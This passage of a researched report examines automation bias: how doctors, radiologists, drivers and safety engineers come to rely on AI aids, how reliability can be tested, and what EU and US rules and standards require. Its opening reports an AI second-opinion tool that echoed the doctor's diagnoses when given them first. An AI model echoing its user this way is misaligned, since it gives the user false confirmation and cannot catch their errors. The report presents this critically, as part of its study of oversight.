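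When doctors in the trial asked the AI for a second opinion, the software received their answer before producing its own supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the doctor's input. An AI that repeats the doctor's guess cannot correct it, and the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation. Developers could avoid this by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

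Hospitals also have to make sure that, in daily work, radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's result. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists whose worklist showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal. Some read all the "normal" ones in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, so they knew the AI's classification before they opened an image. To prevent this, hospitals need software that hides the result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

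The AI can also read first, with a person reviewing its decision. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI instead of a colleague, perhaps because people are more willing to contradict software. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because, at the chosen threshold, the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women, which gave second readers more errors to correct.

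### Letting people see the AI fail

If people relax because they have never seen an aid fail, showing them its mistakes might make them more careful. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new task, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

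Seeing failures does lower reliance, but not by much. Under these rules, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. If participants expected the success rates to stay the same, their bids should have fallen by about 20 cents, but they fell by 6. Participants also bid less for the more reliable tool than it was worth.

The bids measured willingness to use the tool, but people can lose confidence in an aid without learning which of its answers to check. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people from using the tool more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the physicians saw every patient's outcome and still didn't notice that the AI's labels were meaningless.

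Inserting test targets gives people clearer feedback. At airports, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A hospital or control room could add cases that contain a known problem. The AI must leave at least some of these problems unmarked, because finding a marked one only rewards people for following the AI.

In the earlier example, an operator reviews 100 cases a day and meets a real problem that the AI missed about once in 100 working days. With one inserted case a week, the operator would meet a problem about once in five days, for 0.2% more work. The inserted cases would also measure how well the operator checks, though slowly. If someone missed 30 of 50 inserted cases in a year, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. A manager would learn more by pooling the results of a whole team.

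Frequent failures alone are not enough to keep people checking. In Skitka's study, the aid failed a dozen times in about an hour, and the students still missed many of the events it didn't announce. Telling people about each miss immediately may matter more than the number of misses. Staff who receive inserted targets might just learn to recognise the artificial ones, so a trial would have to show that they also find more of the real problems the AI fails to detect.

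Staff can also mistake a test for a real case. A hospital that adds a test scan showing a tumour to a worklist must withdraw it before anyone contacts a patient, and the Baltimore school's cancelled gun alert shows that a withdrawal can fail to reach someone. The method is hardly usable on the road, because placing a stopped lorry on a motorway as a test would be dangerous.

### Practice with the AI switched off

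Inserted targets train people to check an aid but may not preserve their ability to work without one. Bainbridge (1983) proposed that plant operators take manual control briefly each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. She added that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated.

Practising on real patients means giving up the AI's help. In the mammography example, switching the AI off for one working day in 20 would add about five missed cancers per 1,000. Practising on stored scans with known diagnoses avoids these misses and lets the radiologist learn the right answer immediately. But this doesn't show how carefully the radiologist searches in the clinic.

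AI-free days may not be enough to maintain performance. The Polish colonoscopy doctors already worked some days without AI, and researchers measured the disputed fall in detection on those days. Pesapane's team recommends teaching radiologists about common AI failures and training them on cases where the AI and the reader disagreed, according to AuntMinnieEurope. This would focus training on the cases where a person is most needed, but the team's experiment did not test this approach.

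### Cars that let the driver steer

Most drivers still get practice driving without automation on ordinary roads, but they have difficulty staying involved while it is on. Some Level 2 systems keep steering when the driver makes a small correction, while others stop. Drivers may become reluctant to correct the car if they have to reactivate the system afterward.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Some owned Ford or Nissan systems, which allowed shared steering, and the rest owned GM or Tesla systems, which did not. They watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. On an empty road, the two groups were about equally likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% less likely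 to say so when passing a trailer whose tyres touched the lane line, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving.

These are relative differences. If half of the other owners would have kept their hands off beside the weaving trailer, 48% less would mean about a quarter. The answers also describe intentions, which people may not carry out on a long drive. Tesla buyers may also differ from Nissan buyers in ways unrelated to steering.

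Most owners believed that their car allowed shared steering, including many whose car did not. This favours IIHS's explanation, because the difference is then unlikely to come from what owners had read about the design. They may have picked up a habit from how the car responded. Each group also included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so hands-free operation is a less likely cause.

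Being ready to steer helps only a driver who has noticed the danger. Ford's BlueCruise allows shared steering, but neither driver in the two fatal crashes steered away.

### What attention warnings achieve

Shared steering is one feature IIHS checks in its safeguard ratings. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems. One (Lexus Teammate) was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In the tests, engineers covered the monitoring camera, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and, in hands-free cars, held a foam block the size of a phone.

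| Time since the driver disengaged | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Begun a warning of two kinds, such as sound and light |
| 20 seconds | Added a third kind of warning or begun to slow down |
| 35 seconds | Begun to slow down |

If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must also call for help and prevent the automation from restarting on that drive. To rate well, it must not let the automation run with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking switched off. Seven systems did not give a two-part warning within 15 seconds. No system did well in every category, but at least one did well in each, so manufacturers already know how to build all of these safeguards.

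The Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both BlueCruise crashes, was among those rated poor. Yet Ford's systems met all the requirements for attention reminders and came close to meeting those for driver monitoring. They did not detect that the driver's hands were holding the foam block. IIHS published this result nine days after the Philadelphia crash, in which the monitoring system classified a driver who was probably holding a phone as attentive.

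The timing requirements are better suited to a driver who has fallen asleep or stopped paying attention altogether than to one who keeps glancing at a screen. At 74.7 mph, a car travels more than 330 metres in ten seconds. The driver in San Antonio went back to the touchscreen even though his warnings came after five seconds, sooner than IIHS requires.

Warnings change behaviour, and drivers in the month-long Tesla trial learned to respond to them sooner. But a warning can only get drivers to look back at the road or put their hands back on the wheel, and more than a quarter of the drivers tested by Victor and colleagues hit an obstacle they were looking at. The ratings describe equipment, so learning whether better-rated systems prevent injuries would require comparing crash rates.

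### What jurors think of a doctor who overrules the AI

Doctors have another reason to follow an AI, since they may be sued if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) drew attention to experiments suggesting that this fear is justified. The main results had appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the story mentioned an AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

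| What participants read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its rate of wrong "all clear" results given | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the other case, 79% sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the lung abnormality. Bernstein, who led the research, suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right. Telling participants how often the AI errs made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

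In these figures, a doctor who dismisses a correct flag faces much more blame than one who misses the same bleed without AI, but a doctor who misses a bleed that the AI also missed faces no more blame, and perhaps less. The legal risk therefore encourages doctors to act on every flag but gives them no extra reason to search images the AI has left unmarked, where reliance did the most damage in the mammography experiments. In the earlier example, where one case in 100 has the problem, acting on every flag would send 11 healthy people for tests for each sick one.

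The order of work also affects blame. In a second experiment, published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Deciding first made little difference in Pesapane's experiment, so it may protect doctors in court more than it protects patients. The extra work is modest if doctors reread only the scans that the AI flags.

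Participants in such experiments read a short story and answer a question, while real jurors hear opposing experts and have to persuade one another. Every story involved a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis, so the experiments don't show how jurors would judge a doctor who followed an AI's false alarm and caused a needless operation. Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, but settlements depend partly on what lawyers expect a jury to do, and a doctor's fear of a lawsuit can affect care even if no one sues.

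The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws protecting physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, 2026). It wants responsibility to fall on manufacturers, and on hospitals that make staff use a particular product. In an Alabama case over a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

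The effect of such a law on checking would depend on its wording. Protecting doctors whether they accept or reject the AI's advice would remove a reason to defer to it. But if courts took "as intended" to mean following the advice, overruling the AI would become even riskier for doctors legally.

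## How much testing it takes to justify reliance, and who must do it

Whether a doctor was right to follow an AI depends partly on how often that AI fails. The failure rate is hard to measure when the AI seldom fails, because a test can run for a long time without a failure.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an alarm system misses a proportion p of real problems. The chance that it catches n problems in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of successes makes a high p implausible, and statisticians usually rule out any value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. For a long run, the highest value left is:

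highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By this "rule of three", an engineer must test the system on about 30,000 real problems without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000.

Only cases with a real problem count towards the 30,000. In the AI group of the MASAI screening trial, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers among about 53,000 women, or one in every 126. At that rate, finding 30,000 cancers would mean screening almost 3.8 million women. The operator who reviews 100 cases a day, with a real problem in one case per 1,000, would need 300,000 working days to see 30,000 real problems.

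A single miss raises the requirement to about 47,000 problems, and a second raises it to about 63,000. A good system can also fail the test through bad luck. A system that misses one problem in 100,000, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 30,000 problems.

The rule holds only if the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. Testing an AI on thirty thousand scans from one hospital's machine gives little evidence of how it will perform on scans from another machine.

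Some industries need far lower failure rates than one in 10,000. Bye notes that AI engineers may talk of 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Demonstrating a rate that low by testing alone would take three million trials without a failure.

### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to fully self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the 2024 rate of about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, they would need 250 million miles.

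Real cars will have some failures, and allowing for them makes the distances much longer.

| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

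The bottom row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and that the test has an 80% chance of showing it. If the cars prevented only 5% of deaths, the test would require 215 billion miles. A company can therefore measure its crash rate before release but not its death rate, and one can fall while the other rises.

Privately owned cars have since covered hundreds of millions of miles with partial automation on, but even that is too few. Ford's three reported fatal crashes in roughly 500 million hands-free miles give a rate of 0.6 per 100 million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.8. That range includes the national death rate, even before allowing for unreported crashes and road type.

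### Updates, simulation and staged release

Test results apply only to the version that was tested. Suppose a manufacturer's cars drive 250 million automated miles a year and it updates the driving software every three months. Each version then covers about 63 million miles before the next one replaces it, less than a quarter of the 275 million miles.

The manufacturer can count miles driven before the update only if it can show that the update did not make the car's driving worse. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes prove that a change affects only one function, but retraining a neural network can change its response to any image. Rerunning the old test cases can show that the new version still handles them, but the new version may make mistakes elsewhere that the old one did not. Morey and colleagues warn that repairs carry the same risk. A company therefore cannot simply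 fix a failure, delete it from the record and keep counting miles.

Simulation can replace some of the miles if engineers split the crash rate into two parts:

crash rate = how often a hazard arises × how often the car and driver fail to deal with it

Suppose a car comes upon a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 100,000 miles, and the manufacturer will accept one resulting collision per 100 million miles. The car and driver can then fail in at most one of every 1,000 encounters. Engineers could show that they meet this limit with about 3,000 simulated or staged encounters without a collision, instead of 300 million miles on the road.

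The frequency of stopped vehicles must still be measured on real roads. The simulation must reproduce what a camera picks up at 75 mph in the dark and include a realistic driver. In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, 28% of drivers hit the obstacle when the car did not respond. With such drivers, the car could be allowed to fail in at most about one encounter in 280.

Releasing an update to some cars first limits the harm a faulty update can do. If 25,000 cars receive it and each drives 30 automated miles a day, they cover 22.5 million miles in a month. A fault that caused a crash every million miles would produce about 22 crashes, enough for the company to notice. But a fault that added one death per 100 million miles would have an 80% chance of causing no deaths that month.

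Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, but doubt that even these methods can establish safety before cars go on sale. They therefore want regulators to plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence accumulates.

### High averages and inconsistent answers

A system can pass a very large test and still be dangerous if the score averages critical errors with many less important results. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. One criterion for the diagnosis is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. Suppose they make up 12% in one patient, and the software misses half of them but classifies every other cell correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, but it reports 6% plasma cells, so the patient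 appears not to meet the criterion.

Accuracy also does not show whether a model will give the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they passed an average of only 86% of groups when passing required four correct answers to each of the four versions.

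If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would help only with the questions a model sometimes got right.

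Using a second company's model as a check may not help much either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. This matters for aids that monitor camera feeds or read scans. Bye notes that engineers can to some extent verify that specialised detection software gives the same output for the same input, so it may be more consistent than a general-purpose model, although a real camera never supplies exactly the same image twice.

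Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates they report are probably higher than in everyday use. Individuals working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and the researchers did not measure how consistent people were across versions, so the results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. But they show that a user who has watched a model handle three similar cases has only limited grounds for trusting it on the fourth.

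### Testing the person and the AI together

Testing the AI alone, however accurately, does not measure what its users do when it is wrong. Morey and colleagues developed Joint Activity Testing, in which people work through realistic cases with and without the AI. Testers include cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each kind separately. In the researchers' nurse experiment, which used this method, an overall average could have hidden the damage done by misleading predictions.

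Hospitals need the test even if their staff are experienced, because neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, according to Morey and colleagues. Users' opinions can't replace the test either. In an experiment by the research organisation METR, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

A joint test can be fairly small if it uses selected cases. The formula for the joint miss rate includes the AI's own miss rate, which a developer can measure by running the AI on stored scans with known diagnoses. Only the two human miss rates require human readers. About 90 readings of cancers that the AI misses would measure a human miss rate of around 61% to within ten percentage points. Ten radiologists could each read nine such scans, though the test would need somewhat more readings because those by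 the same person are not independent. Collecting 90 such cancers in ordinary screening would take roughly 114,000 scans, because an AI that misses a tenth of cancers leaves one unmarked in about every 1,260 scans.

Selected cases may make people more alert because the AI fails often in them. Morey and colleagues also acknowledge that their method requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone. They are developing software and a simplified guide to reduce the cost.

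Joint tests also go out of date. A new display, a different alert threshold or a year of experience can change how people respond. Repeating the whole test after every update would be impractical for most hospitals. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun the AI on stored cases each time, and repeat the joint test when the display changes or the AI starts making different mistakes.

### Resting safety on a separate system

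Engineers don't have to prove that an AI almost never fails if safety depends on something else. Bye describes a machine-learning program that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a standard controller was unsuitable. A nuclear plant could use such a program if a separate conventional system handled emergency shutdown. Nuclear engineers traditionally protect shutdown systems with analogue backups, mathematical proofs of how the software behaves, and different kinds of equipment.

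An independent shutdown system greatly reduces the testing needed. If a plant can tolerate one dangerous failure per million operations, showing that a single system meets that limit would take three million trials without a failure. If the AI fails once in 1,000 operations, and the shutdown system independently fails one time in 1,000 when needed, the two together meet the limit. Engineers can check each with about 3,000 failure-free trials. But if one AI failure in 100 also disables the shutdown system, dangerous failures become 11 times as frequent.

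The approach works only where a simple system can detect danger and there is a safe state to move to. A reactor can shut down when a temperature passes a limit, but no simple device can detect that a radiologist and an AI have both missed a tumour.

Cars fall in between, because automatic emergency braking is a backup that becomes less dependable at high speed. The NTSB (2026) has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would set maximum speeds for partial automation based on what the whole system can do. With a lower limit, safety would depend more on automatic braking and less on the driver's attention.

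### Safety engineers who use AI

Before anyone tests a system, safety engineers list what could go wrong with it. Some now ask a language model for a first draft. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that these engineers may overlook the same hazards as the model. For a robot that cares for elderly people, a model might list collisions and mechanical failures but leave out how someone with dementia could respond to a warning. An engineer who starts from that list may correct its entries without noticing the missing category, much as a radiologist may miss a tumour that the AI has not marked. The omission can then carry over into testing, because engineers seldom test for hazards they have not listed.

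Siddique illustrates the argument with invented numbers. An engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards, and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft under time pressure, they find only about 9% of the hazards the AI missed, so the final list contains 68% of all hazards. If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the list contains 90%.

The 9% comes from multiplying several assumed penalties, the largest of which is that reviewers spend only 30% of their effort looking beyond the draft. Nobody has measured these penalties in safety engineering. But even with milder penalties, engineers who review this AI's draft do worse than those who work alone, unless they keep at least two-thirds of their usual ability to find the hazards the AI missed. If the AI found 80% of hazards, keeping about 30% of that ability would be enough. The problem should shrink as models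 improve, if engineers don't respond by checking even less.

Existing safety standards have procedures for approving software tools, but Siddique points out that these check whether a tool's output is correct, not how it affects the engineer's thinking. An assessor cannot tell from a finished hazard list whether an engineer thought independently or only edited a draft, so Siddique wants assessors to ask how the team produced it. Engineers could write their own list first, which would take little effort and leave a record of how many hazards they and the tool each found.

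### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk AI in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, detect malfunctions and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

These duties are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including safety components in electricity and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*.

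The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows such a standard can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

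The amendment also narrows the rules by treating an AI as having a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The rules exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance. A company might therefore describe software that suggests valve settings as user assistance and argue that the stricter rules do not apply, even if operators come to depend on it as a safeguard. The law also weakens organisations' duty to train staff, from ensuring that staff understand AI well enough to taking measures to support that understanding.

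Some products fall under separate laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, moved machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The AI Act also leaves cars mainly to vehicle-approval law.

It is unclear how regulators would check whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check this. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on AI providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias.

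Both criticisms seem justified. A company could try to meet the awareness duty with a paragraph in the manual, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests this would not prevent the bias. Morey and colleagues similarly object that Article 14 requires human oversight but does not address how AI changes people's decisions. A regulator could make the duty much more useful by asking for the results of a joint test.

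### What US rules require

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors, but only if it does not analyse images or certain signals, and if doctors can independently review the reasons for its advice so that they need not rely mainly on it. The second condition is based on the assumption that doctors who can check the reasons will do so, which the experiments on explanations give grounds to doubt.

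The FDA examines some effects on users. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, its guidance recommends studies that compare readers' performance with and without the aid. These studies test the reader and software together, but to reveal over-reliance they would have to report readers' results separately for cases the software missed.

The agency also expects usability tests for devices where a user's mistake could cause serious harm. Guidance from 2016 suggests testing at least 15 people from each user group. If none of the 15 made a serious mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. Such a test is good for finding confusing buttons but cannot show that over-reliance is rare.

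US law deals with updates more directly. Since 2022, a manufacturer submitting a device has been able to include a plan for future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This lets companies correct an AI quickly, but patients then depend on the plan's tests to detect a drop in accuracy.

The NTSB found that the United States lacked federal guidelines for how manufacturers should implement Level 2 automation in cars. It issued six new recommendations after the BlueCruise crashes. Besides the two on crash notification and data recording, it asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up repeated short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, and alerts drivers soon enough to keep such lapses short.

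The NTSB asked Ford to make the same improvements to its driver monitoring. It also wants BlueCruise to work only with emergency braking switched on, and to allow less speeding. These recommendations are sensible responses to the failures investigators found, but the NTSB cannot enforce them. In April 2026 it asked the government and Ford to reply within 90 days.

### Standards for cars and medical software

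Engineering standards are more detailed than these laws. *ISO 26262*, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, covers hazards caused by equipment malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The least controllable category covers situations that fewer than 90% of drivers could handle.

The drivers studied by Victor and colleagues would fall into that category, since 28% of them crashed. But their cars had not malfunctioned, so *ISO 26262* would not cover those crashes. A second standard, *ISO 21448*, is more relevant to over-reliance because it covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as those caused by a sensor's limited range or foreseeable misuse by the driver.

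Medical manufacturers instead divide the work among three standards. *IEC 62304* sets out how to develop, test and update medical software, including parts bought from other companies. *ISO 14971* covers risk management for the whole device, and *IEC 62366-1* covers mistakes people make when using it.

| Rule or standard | Status in late 2026 | AI model | Rest of the software stack | User's behaviour |
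|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy and robustness | Cybersecurity and record-keeping | Awareness of automation bias |
| FDA device rules | In force | Evidence of performance | Software and cybersecurity of the device | Usability tests and some reader studies |
| NTSB recommendations | Not binding | Speed limits that match the system's abilities | Crash data and emergency braking | Stricter driver monitoring |
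| *ISO 26262* | Voluntary | Malfunctions | Electronic and software faults | Whether drivers can control a fault |
| *ISO 21448* | Voluntary | Limits of performance | Limits of sensors | Foreseeable misuse |
| *IEC 62304* | Voluntary, but regulators recognise it | Development and changes | Bought-in software and updates | Not covered |
| *ISO 14971* and *IEC 62366-1* | Voluntary, but regulators recognise them | Risks from wrong output | Risks from faults | Errors in use |

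The manufacturer is responsible for most of this testing, but it cannot test every hospital's scanners, network and staffing. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system's performance. A hospital could do both and still not know how many cancers its radiologists miss when the AI marks nothing, and none of the rules in the table limits that number.
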